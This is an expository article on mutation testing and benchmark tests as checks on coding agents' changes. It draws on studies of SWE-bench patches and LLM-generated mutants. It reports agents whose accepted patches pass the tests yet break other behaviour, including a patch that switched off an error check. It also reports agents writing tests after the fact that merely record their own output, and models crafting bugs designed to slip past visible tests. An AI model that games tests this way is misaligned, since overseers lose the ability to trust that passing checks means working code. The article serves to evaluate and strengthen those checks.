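*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes a developer who had agents rebuild an internal dashboard and write all its tests, with little oversight beyond manual testing and watching the coverage. One file of small data-conversion helpers had 100% statement coverage and 75% branch coverage, but the mutation tool Stryker found 13 surviving mutants in it. The file had no unit tests. Its coverage came from one large acceptance test that ran the helpers without checking their results. An agent that later changed one of those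 helpers could have broken a graph in the user interface with every test still passing.

The developer then had an agent analyze the surviving mutants and plan which tests to improve first. Stryker's report was too large for the agent to read easily, so the developer generated a script to query it. The script can limit its list to files changed since the last commit, show the lines with the most survivors, and indicate whether a file needs stronger assertions or additional tests.

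Looking at particular files matters because a single score for the repository is a poor measure of how well the tests constrain the code an agent is about to edit. Suppose the shop's program has 1,000 non-equivalent mutants and the tests kill 900, for a score of 90%. The fee function has seven of the 1,000, and its three survivors lower the overall score by only 0.3 percentage points. But an agent asked to add express delivery would be working on the code that contains those three survivors.

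Surviving mutants also tend to occur on the same lines. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) generated every mutant their operators allowed on lines involved in 1,502 past bug fixes at Google. Mutants on the same line usually had the same outcome, either killed by the tests or surviving. A repository-wide average mutation score therefore mixes lines that the tests check well with lines they hardly check, and an agent's task may involve only the latter.

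### Equivalent mutants

No tool can identify every equivalent mutant, because the problem is undecidable. This means that no algorithm can take any two programs and always determine correctly whether they behave the same. A short argument shows why. Let P be any program that prints nothing, and consider this function:

```
f():
    run P
    return 5
```

A function might run a program P and then return 5, while a mutant of it runs P and then returns 6. If P finishes, the two functions return different values. If P runs forever, neither returns anything, so the mutant is equivalent to the original. An algorithm that recognized all equivalent mutants could therefore determine, for any program P, whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general algorithm can do this.

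Many equivalent mutants are still easy to recognize. At Google, Petrović and colleagues use rules for common patterns. For example, a Java collection's size is never negative, so a mutant that replaces "size equals 0" with "size is at most 0" must be equivalent, and the tool doesn't generate it.

Other cases depend on what counts as an input or as behavior. Mutant 8 is equivalent only while totals are whole numbers. If the shop starts to accept a total of 49.50, the mutant gives that customer free delivery and the original doesn't. Google also treats a mutant as equivalent if it removes a cache, which stores results so the program doesn't have to recompute them. Without the cache, the program gives the same answers more slowly. An owner whose checkout has to respond within a second might count that speed as behavior to preserve, and would then want to know that no test checks it.

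Estimates of the share of mutants that are equivalent vary widely. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite a range of 4% to 39%. If 39% were equivalent, a suite that killed all the other mutants would have a raw score of only 61%. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, treat the share as negligible. They remove mutants that don't compile or that duplicate other code word for word, but leave equivalent ones in the count.

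That shortcut is reasonable when researchers compare methods over thousands of mutants, if the share of equivalent mutants is small. It is riskier for a single function. One equivalent mutant among eight lowered the shop's score from 57% to 50%, and someone who mistook it for a gap in the suite could waste time trying to write an impossible test.

Language models can help identify which surviving mutants are equivalent to the original code. Shu and colleagues compared them with ten earlier detection methods on 3,302 Java and 1,088 C pairs of original and mutated code. They scored each method by F1, which falls when a detector misses equivalent mutants or wrongly labels others as equivalent. On Java, the language models' average F1 was 75% higher than that of compiler-based methods and 19% higher than that of older machine-learning classifiers. Language models trained further on labeled examples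 did best, ahead of those given only instructions.

If a detector labels a killable mutant as equivalent, a real gap in the test suite disappears from the owner's list. Missing an equivalent mutant only wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, so a detector used before a delegated change should leave doubtful cases on the list.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a Meta tool that spares engineers from looking at equivalent mutants. The tool generates mutants, then writes tests that kill them, and engineers review only the tests. If a test passes on the original and fails on a mutant, the two programs must behave differently, so the mutant isn't equivalent. The tool may still waste effort trying to kill equivalent mutants.

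### Cost and Google's practice

In *Mutation 2000*, Offutt and Untch wrote that mutation testing was not widely used in practice because it required so much computation. Even for a modest project with a ten-minute suite and 1,000 mutants, running all the tests on every mutant takes almost seven days on one machine. A tool can save much of that time by running only the tests that reach the changed line and by working on several mutants at once. The developer of the dashboard still found the method too demanding to run continuously, and started incremental runs by hand.

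Google has a repository of about two billion lines and runs more than 500 million tests a day. According to Petrović and colleagues, computing a mutation score for the whole repository is not feasible. They also found no useful way to present such a score to developers, because developers can't tell from it which test to write. Google instead generates mutants for each proposed change when a developer sends it for review.

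The system first measures coverage and selects the changed lines that at least one test runs. It skips the other lines because every mutant there would survive, and the coverage report already shows that they are untested. It also excludes code that developers rarely want to test, such as logging statements. On each remaining line, it makes one mutant and runs the tests that cover that line. Surviving mutants appear as comments for the author and the reviewers, who can click "Please fix" or "Not useful". The system limits the total number of mutants shown to seven times the number of files in the change.

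Petrović and colleagues measured how much each restriction saves on a random sample of 5,000 changes:

| Mutants generated | Median per change | Middle half of changes |
|---|---|---|
| All that the operators allow | 820 | 460 to 1,734 |
| One per line | 77 | 31 to 138 |
| One per line, without the excluded code | 7 | 3 to 19 |

The exclusions save people's time as well as computing time. When Google began mutation testing, developers considered 85% of the mutants they saw unproductive, even though the system was already showing only a sample. Some were equivalent to the original code, but the harder problem was mutants that a test could kill but nobody wanted a test for. One example changes the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16. The list grows as needed, so its initial capacity is incidental in almost any program, and a test that checked it would over-specify the behavior.

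As the team built up more than a hundred exclusion rules from developers' feedback, the share of productive mutants rose from 15% to 89%. But developers rated only about 3% of the mutants they saw, so these percentages describe the mutants they felt strongly enough about to rate.

Sampling one mutant per line makes sense if the tests usually kill all of a line's mutants or none of them, but it can miss the gaps in the fee function. The line with the free-delivery limit has two killed mutants and two survivors, not counting the equivalent one. The member line has one of each, and the only mutant on the last line is killed. If the tool picks one mutant per line at random, there is a one in four chance that it picks only killed ones and reports no gap. Google's system mutates a file again whenever somebody changes it, so it has repeated chances to find a gap. An owner who runs a sampled tool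 only once before handing over a task might do better to generate every mutant for the few functions the agent will edit.

The choice of operators also affects what a tool can find. None of Google's five operators replaces one number with another, so the system could miss the untested member fee no matter how often it ran.

Existing tests killed 87.5% of the almost 17 million mutants in Google's records. Petrović and colleagues warn that this is not a mutation score in the usual sense, because the system never generates most of the possible mutants. All of the mutants were in code that tests already ran and of the kind that developers want to test, so another project could not fairly compare its own score with this one.

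Developers do appear to act on surviving mutants. In the study of testing practices, the median number of reported survivors per change fell from one at the start of a review to zero by the time the developer submitted the change. Files in which developers had seen more mutants also had fewer survivors in later changes. The researchers did not assign projects to mutation testing at random, so other differences between projects may explain part of this.

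Google's timing suits a developer who is about to submit new code and wants to know whether the tests check it, but an owner who wants to protect old behavior has to run the tool before the agent starts. If the agent has already deleted the line `if member: return 2`, the tool has no member fee to mutate and can't report a surviving mutant there. Mutating the old lines beforehand shows which of their effects the suite would protect.

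### Mutants in agents' patches

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) reports kill rates for code that agents wrote. The three Microsoft researchers studied patches that 18 models produced in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. The tasks for this experiment came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. The study is mainly about unnecessary edits, but the researchers also used mutation testing to assess the quality of the tests that agents added.

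They used only patches that had solved their task and that changed both code and tests, and they placed the mutants in the lines the agent had changed. Of 387 eligible tasks, 271 passed the validity checks, which left 1,962 mutants. Most of the other tasks failed because of differences in the test environment. The researchers first ran each set of tests on the agent's unmutated patch, then counted a mutant as killed only if a test that had passed on that patch failed on the mutant.

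| Tests | Mutants killed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests, in the files the agent went on to edit | 45.6% | 41.1% to 50.1% |
| Tests that the agent added or edited | 68.1% | 63.7% to 72.5% |
| Those whole files after the agent's edits | 79.7% | 76.2% to 83.1% |
| The benchmark's task tests | 77.1% | 73.6% to 80.5% |

The benchmark counts an issue as solved when all its task tests pass after the change. These are either fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the change, or pass-to-pass tests, which already passed.

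The researchers obtained the 45.6% figure by running only the old versions of the test files that the agent had edited, without the rest of each project's existing tests. Adding tests can't reduce the number of killed mutants, so the full inherited suites would have killed at least 45.6% of the mutants and perhaps many more.

The location of the mutants matters even more. They are in newly patched code, and the old tests were written before the patch. Some of that code's behavior is the fix itself, which the old tests could not have been expected to check. The experiment therefore measures how well those tests would detect a further mistake in the agent's new code. Measuring how well they protected the old behavior from the agent would have required mutating the original code.

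Equivalent mutants can't explain much of the low figure. The percentages are shares of all 1,962 mutants, including any equivalent ones. But the task tests, together with scripts that a language model wrote to compare the programs' behavior, detected 1,661 mutants, and the agents' tests killed another 81, so at least 1,742 were not equivalent. Even if all the remaining 220 were equivalent, the corrected figure for the existing tests would be about 51%.

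The agents' tests killed 102 (22.7%) of the mutants that survived the task tests. These kills came from only 46 of the 271 tasks. Both sets of tests did poorly on mutants in code that a task did not need, killing 31.2% of them.

The 569 mutants that changed a constant were the largest group and the hardest for the task tests to detect. The tests killed 66.3% of them, compared with 88.5% of the mutants that changed a condition. The shop's tests have the same kind of gap because they don't check the member fee.

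An agent's tests can have a high kill rate and still assert the wrong results, because mutation testing treats the current program as the standard and measures only whether tests detect changes to it. In 52% of the patches with edited tests that the researchers could trace, the agent wrote all of its surviving tests after the last code edit that the task needed. Such tests may only record what the new code does. If an agent wrongly set the non-member fee to 6 and then wrote a test asserting 6, that test would kill the mutant that returns 7, but it would also fail when somebody restored the correct fee of 5.

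## Whether mutation scores predict real regressions

With its two extra tests, the shop's suite kills every mutant in the table that a test could kill. The owner still doesn't know whether it would catch an agent's mistakes, which may look nothing like the tool's mutants. Mutation testing relies on an argument to get from one to the other:

1. Competent programmers write programs that are correct or nearly correct (the competent programmer hypothesis).
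2. Tests that catch simple faults also catch most complex ones (the coupling effect).
3. A suite that kills the mutants will therefore catch most real faults.

Budd and colleagues base the competent programmer hypothesis on the assumption that the programmer understands the task well, so even a faulty program is close to a correct one. The coupling effect, in which tests that detect simple errors also detect complex ones, comes from *Hints on Test Data Selection* by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), who claim in the abstract only that it holds "in many cases". In *Test vs Mutant*, Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026) quote a version without that qualification, in which tests that detect every simple error are sensitive enough to detect the complex ones too. Both versions are claims about how programs and tests usually behave, not theorems.

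The strengthened suite shows how coupling is supposed to work. If an agent mistakenly raises both the free-delivery limit to 60 and the member fee to 3, the test of `fee(50, no)` fails because of the wrong limit and the test of `fee(20, yes)` fails because of the wrong member fee, even if nobody thought of that combination in advance.

The argument also has an unstated premise, that a tool's operators produce the simple faults programmers really make.

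### Real faults and their mutants

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they prepared a faulty version and a corrected version that differed only by the fix. Each fault also had at least one developer-written test that failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one. They compared each suite with and without such a test, which gave 480 pairs. If mutants can stand in for real faults, the test that catches the fault should also kill mutants that the suite had missed.

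| Effect of the added test on statement coverage | Pairs | Pairs in which it killed more mutants | Average number of extra mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rose | 222 | 209 (94%) | 28 |
| Coverage stayed the same | 258 | 153 (59%) | 2 |

A test that reaches code the suite never ran kills many mutants there, but a coverage report would already have shown that gap. The second row is more informative because the suite already ran the code but checked it too weakly. In those cases, a real fault typically corresponded to very few mutants, so adding a test that caught it hardly changed the mutation score.

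At least one mutant was coupled to 73% of the faults. Just and colleagues examined the other 95 by hand and found that better mutation operators could have produced mutants coupled to 32 of them. In one of these, a programmer had passed a function the right arguments in the wrong order, and in another, the code looked for the first dot in a name instead of the last. The researchers could think of no suitable operator for the remaining 63.

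These faults are a reasonable model of escaped regressions in that the existing tests passed despite each of them. But some had probably been in the code from the start, so not all of them broke behavior that once worked.

### A new rule that no mutant contains

Suppose the shop's owner tells the agent that members get free express delivery on orders of 30 or more, and the agent applies the rule to standard delivery as well:

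```
fee(total, member):
    if total >= 50: return 0
    if member and total >= 30: return 0
    if member: return 2
    return 5
```

Members with totals from 30 to 49 now pay nothing, and the shop loses 2 on each of those orders. The strengthened suite still passes, and would pass even with an added test that `fee(49, no)` is 5, because its only calls for a member use a total of 20. None of the operators behind the eight mutants inserts a new rule, so the score of 7/7 did not measure whether the suite would catch this one.

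A test that `fee(40, yes)` is 2 would catch the fault. If the owner had added that test to the original three, it would also have killed mutant 7, which raises the member fee to 3, so the fault is coupled to a mutant by Just and colleagues' criterion. But the owner killed mutant 7 with `fee(20, yes)`, which doesn't catch the fault, and now no surviving mutant gives anyone a reason to test another member order.

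Just and colleagues compared test suites and found that tests which catch real faults usually kill extra mutants. An owner who writes tests to kill mutants relies on the converse, that tests which kill mutants usually catch real faults. The shop example shows that the converse can fail, but finding out how often it holds requires statistical evidence.

### Mutation scores and suite size

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and checked which ones caught the real faults. Suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to catch them, and this relationship was stronger than the one for statement coverage. But the study did not control for the number of tests in each suite, which can inflate both relationships.

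Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, did control for suite size. They pooled developer-written and generated tests for four C and five Java programs with known real faults, then drew many suites from the pool. Among suites of the same size, mutation score correlated only weakly with real fault detection. Size and score each had some independent influence on detection, but even together they predicted it rather poorly.

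The researchers also found that the suites with the highest mutation scores caught significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size. Their finding that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults helps explain how the top suites could do better despite the weak correlation. Suppose 8 of 1,000 mutants behave like real faults. One suite could kill 900 mutants and miss all 8, while another kills only 700 but gets all 8. A suite that kills 997 leaves only three survivors, so it must have killed at least five of the 8. On these figures, the score is a poor guide to how well a suite catches real faults until it is very high.

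Papadakis and colleagues list ten earlier studies of mutants and real faults. The six that didn't control for suite size all supported the use of mutants, while the four that did had mixed results. Two of those four disagree even though they used the same C program of about 5,000 lines and the same 38 known faults. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled the real faults, but Namin and Kakarla later found only a weak correlation. The objection to controlling for size in coverage studies also applies here, since people usually raise a mutation score by adding tests.

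The owner of an inherited suite can't use a mutation score of 90% to predict what share of an agent's regressions the suite would catch. Adding tests to kill the surviving mutants is easier to justify, because suites that kill nearly all their mutants catch more real faults.

### The faults that agents leave behind

All the faults in these two studies predate coding agents, so the results carry over only if agents make similar mistakes. There are reasons to doubt that. An agent may understand the code well and the shop badly, whereas Budd and colleagues assume an author who understands the task. An agent that adds a feature adds conditions, as in the version with free delivery from 30. An agent asked to tidy the code may rewrite a whole function. Here is the fee function rewritten as a table of rates:

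```
rates = [[5, 2],
         [0, 2]]
fee(total, member):
    return rates[total >= 50][member]
```

The first row holds the fees for orders below 50 and the second row the fees for larger orders, with non-members on the left and members on the right. The last value should be 0 instead of 2, so members now pay for delivery on large orders. The strengthened suite still passes because it has no test for a member with a large order.

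This program satisfies the competent programmer hypothesis, since it is one digit away from a correct program. But that correct program is a table, and the tool made its mutants from the old code's two `if` statements and final `return`. In that code, one `return 0` served both members and non-members, so none of the eight mutants changes the fee only for members with large orders. A mutation score measured before the agent starts shows how well the tests detect small changes to the old code. After a rewrite, small mistakes in the new code can change behavior in quite different ways.

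The agent runs the tests and revises its change until they pass, so any fault in the finished change is one that the suite failed to detect. Nobody filters ordinary mutants this way, and the tests kill many of them immediately.

Direct evidence would come from faults that agents made in ordinary work. Sion and April planned to use such faults in a pilot on 20 small programming tasks, but the agent solved 19. It failed the other because the hidden tests required behavior that the task description had left open. On the three larger services, the agent's final programs passed every hidden test, so all 46 faults in the main study were planted. Sion and April warn that planted faults and mutants "may not represent the faults of agent-produced code".

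Their results still show that two test suites with nearly equal mutation scores can differ in how well they detect another kind of fault. The building agent's tests killed a median of 95.2% of the mutants across the three services but detected only 85.1% of the planted faults. Tests by a separate AI verifier that had read the finished program scored 96.0% on the mutants and detected 93.7% of the planted faults.

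The planted faults were probably harder to find than an average mutant, because each one had to pass a small set of visible tests before Sion and April would use it. Andrews also found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. The agent's real mistakes might therefore be easier to catch than the planted faults. But they could also be harder, since they would have survived the agent's own test runs.

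### Mutants written by language models

A language model might be able to produce mutants that fixed operators can't, such as a new rule or a realistic misunderstanding. Wang and colleagues built SMART, which splits a Java method into sections and searches a collection of 130,000 past bugs for code similar to each one. It then shows the most similar bugs to a language model as examples for generating mutants. The researchers also trained the models on 13,760 mutants that shared a failing test with a real bug. In one case, SMART retrieved a bug in which a programmer had confused rows with columns. It then made the same mistake in the new code by counting columns instead of rows, which an operator that only replaces a `>=` or a number couldn't do.

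The researchers tested SMART on 1,991 real bugs, 701 from open-source projects and the rest from programming contests. They measured the share of bug-revealing tests that also killed at least one mutant. SMART reached 92.6%, compared with 57.9% for LLMut, an earlier method that also uses language models. Part of that gain comes from SMART producing more mutants, which gives each test more chances to kill one. But with the largest model they trained, both methods produced about 23,000 mutants for the open-source bugs, and SMART still scored higher, at 92.9% compared with 77.8%.

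By a stricter measure, the mutants were less realistic. The Ochiai coefficient compares the tests that fail on a mutant with the tests that fail on the real bug:

similarity = tests that fail on both / √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the bug)

If a bug makes one test fail, and a mutant makes that test and three others fail, the similarity is 1/√(1 × 4), or 0.5. SMART's average was 0.38, compared with 0.26 for LLMut, and for the open-source bugs it stayed below 0.30 with every model. A low average is partly to be expected, because the researchers compared all the mutants of a method with the one bug in its history, and a mutant could resemble some other bug that a programmer might have made there.

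SMART also limits each mutant to one line, as do Chang and colleagues, who justify the limit by the competent programmer hypothesis and the coupling effect. Their mutants therefore depend on the same premises as the older ones. The limit is looser than a fixed operator, since one line is enough to give members free delivery from 30:

```
if member: return 0 if total >= 30 else 2
```

But it rules out the rewritten table and any fault that spans several lines.

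There is some evidence that such mutants lead to better tests. In Chang and colleagues' system, AdverTest, one model writes tests while another writes mutants that target what the tests miss. Neither model is given the real bug. On real Java bugs, the resulting tests had a fault detection rate 8.56% higher than those from the best earlier method based on language models. The comparison is between whole systems, so other parts of AdverTest may explain some of the improvement.

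### Mutants built to pass the existing tests

In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) used a model to generate faults closer to those an agent leaves behind. They gave the model a short Python function, a description of its purpose and its existing tests, and asked for a subtle bug that would pass all of those tests but fail on other valid inputs, a method they call test-aware mutation. The model had one attempt per function and couldn't run any code.

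The functions came from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of small programming problems with an average of 7.7 and 3 tests per problem. The researchers checked the mutants against extended suites that the model was not given, with 80 times as many tests for HumanEval and 35 times as many for MBPP. A mutant counted as a success if it passed the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test.

| Source of the mutants | Successes on HumanEval | Successes on MBPP |
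|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown the tests | 144 of 164 (88%) | 299 of 378 (79%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, not shown the tests | 20 of 164 (12%) | 87 of 378 (23%) |
| mutmut, a rule-based tool | 126 of 2,841 (4%) | 195 of 3,427 (6%) |

The percentages understate mutmut's performance because it generated many more mutants per function. Its total of 126 successes on HumanEval is not far below the model's 144. Its main disadvantage is the computation needed to run its 2,715 other mutants. The model's bugs were also no subtler, since the median successful mutant failed a broadly similar share of the hidden tests for all the methods.

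GPT 5.1 Codex Mini needed about 30 seconds per HumanEval problem, while mutmut made and tested a mutant in 2.4 seconds. The model was faster per successful mutant, however, at 37 seconds to mutmut's 54. These times don't include the price of using the model. Equivalent mutants were rare. One of the researchers reviewed all 65 of Gemini's test-aware mutants that had passed both the visible and the hidden tests, and judged nine to be equivalent, out of 542 mutants in total.

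Results depend heavily on the choice of model. On HumanEval, the same prompt succeeded for 81% of problems with GPT 5.1 Codex Mini but only 32% with GPT 4.1 Mini. Wang and colleagues found that, with LLMut on the open-source bugs, 96% of GPT-4o's mutants were not duplicates, compared with 55% for a small DeepSeek model. SMART's extra training raised the small model's figure to 92%.

Kiele and colleagues also gave the model up to two more tries, telling it each time which test had failed and why. This raised Gemini's success rate on HumanEval from 12% to 84% when it couldn't see the tests. A coding agent gets much the same feedback when it runs a suite and revises its work. The experiment shows that a few rounds of this feedback are enough to get a faulty program past the tests, although the model was trying to produce a fault, which a coding agent normally isn't.

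For the same reason, test-aware mutants can't supply a better score. Each one is designed to survive, so a high survival rate mostly reflects the model's skill rather than how likely an agent is to make the same mistakes by accident. The individual mutants are more useful than the score, because each survivor shows a specific way to break the program without failing a test. Given the fee function and its strengthened suite, a capable model might notice that no test covers a member with a large order, and swap the two `if` lines. It might not suggest starting free delivery at 30, because Kiele and colleagues' main prompt forbids arbitrary numbers.

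These functions were small and self-contained and had few tests. A large project would give the model far more to read and would have no hidden suite to confirm that a surviving mutant is a real fault. Of the 65 mutants that passed every test, the reviewer judged 49 to be real bugs that even the extended tests had missed, such as a wrong count when the text to search for is empty. Seven others depended on questions that the problem description left open. For example, one function merged three dictionaries, and nothing specified which value to keep when two of them shared a key. In an existing program, the old code determines which value is kept, but only someone who knows the program's users can say whether anyone relies on that behavior.

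## Patches that pass every test and still change behavior

The mutation experiments used deliberate faults, while research on automated program repair deals with accidental ones. A repair tool takes a program with at least one failing test and tries edits until every test passes. Researchers call the result a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose the shop's code has its two `if` lines in the wrong order, so that members pay 2 even on large orders. To the three original tests the owner adds a fourth, that `fee(60, yes)` is 0, and it fails. A repair tool might discover that deleting the member line makes it pass:

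```
fee(total, member):
    if total >= 50: return 0
    return 5
```

All four tests now pass, but members with small orders pay 5 instead of 2.

Early repair tools often did this. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), Qi and colleagues found in 2015 that most of the plausible patches they studied were equivalent to a single edit that deleted functionality. That same year, Martinez and colleagues checked 84 plausible patches for real Java bugs by hand and could confirm only 11 as correct. Also in 2015, Smith and colleagues showed that a second test suite withheld from the repair tool could expose bad patches that had passed the first. In the shop example, a withheld test that checks that `fee(20, yes)` is 2 would expose the bad patch. Researchers call such patches overfitted, because they fit the tests instead of the behavior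 that the tests sample.

A coding agent working on the benchmark SWE-bench can't overfit in quite this way, because it receives a bug report and the repository but not the tests that the developers wrote for their fix. It can still repair the reported case and break a neighboring one, and the patch counts as a success if none of the benchmark's tests covers the neighboring case.

### Which tests SWE-bench counts

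SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request that was linked to an issue and changed at least one test file. A task's fail-to-pass tests show whether a patch resolves the issue, and its pass-to-pass tests are the benchmark's only check on preserved behavior.

The documentation is not entirely clear about how much of a project's suite the grading uses. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, an overview of the grading software, describes the testing step as "Run the repository's test suite". But the source code in SWE-bench's *Harness API* looks up only the tests on the task's two lists, so a test on neither list can't affect the result. The code marks the task as resolved if every fail-to-pass test passes and no pass-to-pass test fails. A skipped pass-to-pass test counts as maintained, and a task with no pass-to-pass tests gets full marks for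 maintenance.

Wang and colleagues report that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. It does not check behavior that only the project's other test files cover. Suppose the shop keeps its fee tests in one file and its checkout tests in another, and the developers' fix changed only the fee tests. An agent could break the checkout and still be counted as resolving the task. The benchmark's design therefore violates the fourth premise, that the whole suite ran.

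### Running the tests that the benchmark left out

Wang, Pradel and Liu collected the 877 patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from three agents and ran every test file in each project. They counted a patch as wrong if at least one test passed on the developers' fix and failed on the agent's. They repeated those tests 20 times on the developers' fix to exclude any with unstable results, and ignored failures that concerned only coding style.

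| Agent | Accepted patches | Failed the developers' full suite | Differed from the developers' fix in a generated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 91 (29.3%) |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 97 (32.2%) |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 72 (27.2%) |

On average, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed the full suite. One of them was CodeStory's patch for Django, a framework for building websites. The issue concerned an older format for session data, the information a site keeps about a visitor between requests. The patch passed the selected tests but failed a test in another file. That test checks the existing function that decodes the older format, and the patch apparently encoded the data in a way this function could not read.

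An owner who runs the whole suite will see these 68 failures, so they are not escaped regressions. They show the risk of letting an agent run only the tests that seem relevant to its change.

The last column of the table is more worrying for someone who does run every test. Wang and colleagues obtained it with PatchDiff, a tool they built to search for an input on which two patches behave differently. PatchDiff first finds functions that the developers' tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. It gives a language model one of these functions, both patches and the surrounding code, and prompts the model to write a test that passes on one patch and fails on the other. It then runs each test 20 times on both patched versions and keeps only those that passed every time on one version and failed at least once on the other.

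PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' fix. Of those, 83% had passed the project's full test suite. The true share is probably higher than 29.6%, since PatchDiff relied on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and tried at most ten functions per patch.

A patch can differ from the developers' fix without being wrong, so Wang, Pradel and Liu examined a random 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51. The 22 wrong patches had four kinds of fault:

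| Fault | Patches |
|---|---|
| Resolved the issue but broke other behavior | 11 |
| Resolved the issue only for some inputs | 6 |
| Made an unnecessary change that caused harm | 3 |
| Contained a plain coding error | 2 |

The first and third rows matter most for preserved behavior. A patch from the third row correctly changed how Django removed an entry from a dictionary, but it also duplicated the line that adds an item to a list, so the item appeared twice. The full developer suite would have caught only half of the 22.

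### A patch that switched off a check

One of the 11 patches in the first row was for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy rejects points in the plane that have imaginary coordinates. It also has a setting that turns off automatic evaluation, so that an expression such as 1 + 1 stays as written. With evaluation off, SymPy wrongly rejected the point (1, 2) with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted".

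The cause was a function, `im`, that extracts the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, it returned an expression that Python treats as true even when the imaginary part was zero. In simplified form, the original check and the two repairs are:

```
# original
if some coordinate c is a number and im(c) is true:
    raise an error

# CodeStory's patch
if evaluation is on:
    if some coordinate c is a number and im(c) is true:
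        raise an error

# developers' fix
if some coordinate c is a number and im(c) is known not to be zero:
    raise an error
```

The developers corrected the check. CodeStory's patch skips it whenever evaluation is off:

| Point, with evaluation off | Original | CodeStory's patch | Developers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | error | accepted | accepted |
| (*i*, 1) | error | accepted | error |

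The issue described only the first row, and the tests SWE-bench ran did not cover the second. PatchDiff generated the missing test, which creates the point (*i*, 1) with evaluation off and expects an error.

The original program gave the right answer in the second row partly by luck, since it would have rejected any numerical point in that mode. Still, users could rely on never receiving a point with an imaginary coordinate, and after CodeStory's patch they no longer can. The repair tool in the shop example made the same kind of mistake when it removed the member fee. In both cases, the quickest way to stop a wrong result was to remove the code that produced it, which also removed that code's correct behavior in other cases.

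### Adding tests to the benchmark

PatchDiff's tests target one patch at a time. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead generates additional tests for whole tasks, which can be run against every agent's patch. It gives GPT-4o the issue, the project's code and the existing tests, and asks it where new tests belong and what they should contain. It then runs the new tests on the developers' fix and the agents' accepted patches. When the results differed, two of the researchers inspected the case and decided whether the original tests had been too weak.

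They found 26 tasks with insufficient tests in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite, another subset, which has 300 tasks. Some tasks are in both, so the total is 36 distinct tasks. OpenAI had hired 93 developers to select the tasks in Verified, but they mainly looked for vague issues and tests that reject correct patches. A weak test is hard to notice without a wrong patch that passes it.

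One of the 36 tasks came from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its *x* and *y* data. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removed the missing values from *x* and *y* separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. If *x* is 1, missing, 3 and *y* is 2, 4, 6, two *x* values and three *y* values remain, so the patch raises the error. The original test didn't expose this problem because it had missing values in both *x* and *y*, but a new test with missing values only in *x* did.

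The new tests showed that 92 of the 584 accepted patches (15.7%) for the 26 tasks in Verified were wrong, as were 170 of the 599 (28.4%) for the 23 tasks in Lite. These rates apply only to tasks with known weak tests, so they can't be compared directly with the 7.8% above.

Yu and colleagues also give a larger total of 345 wrongly accepted patches, 169 in Verified and 176 in Lite. The new tests exposed some of these, and the rest came from correcting the software that reads test results. SWE-bench determines which tests passed by searching the printed log for their names, and the original code misread many entries that spanned multiple lines. In a Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Errors of this kind appeared in the lists of required tests for 54% of the tasks in Verified. A well-written test that runs as intended can therefore fail to protect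 any behavior if the program that collects the results doesn't record it correctly.

The OpenHands agent has the same score in both studies, 53.0% of Verified, or 265 accepted patches. Yu and colleagues' new tests and corrected log reader lowered its score to 51.8%, removing 6 patches. Running the projects' existing tests removed 19 patches. Judging by this one comparison, an owner would gain more from making sure the agent runs the whole suite than from generating extra tests.

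Many of the patches that Yu and colleagues rejected may have preserved all the old behavior. The seaborn patch, for example, failed to add handling of missing values, which the function had not had before. Yu and colleagues don't separate such incomplete fixes from patches that broke something. The same is true of an earlier check, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), which classed 14 of 112 patches accepted in Verified from an agent running GPT-4 as incorrect and 11 as incomplete.

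### Reverting an agent's edits one at a time

The agents in these studies date from 2024. Goel and colleagues, whose mutation figures appeared earlier, used models from 2025 and 2026 and a different method. They took 6,728 patches, written by 18 models, that had resolved tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and split each patch into units, or blocks of adjacent changed lines. They then restored the old lines of one unit at a time and reran the task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. They counted the unit as needed if any test failed and as unneeded otherwise.

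If a code unit in a patch is unneeded, the program passes the tests with or without that edit. On average, 11% of the code units in a patch were unneeded. This average weights every patch equally, including the many with only one code unit, which is needed by definition. Across all patches, 3,987 of about 15,200 code units (26%) were unneeded.

Accepting both programs in such a pair is a shortcoming of the tests only if the programs can behave differently. To find out whether they do, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. The model saw the issue and the edit but not the task's tests or the developers' fix. The scripts covered 3,559 of the unneeded units, and 3,151 of those units (89%) changed the program's behavior. Many of the edits raised or suppressed an error on an input close to the reported one. As a check on the method,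 the researchers also ran scripts for 112 needed units and detected a change in behavior for every one.

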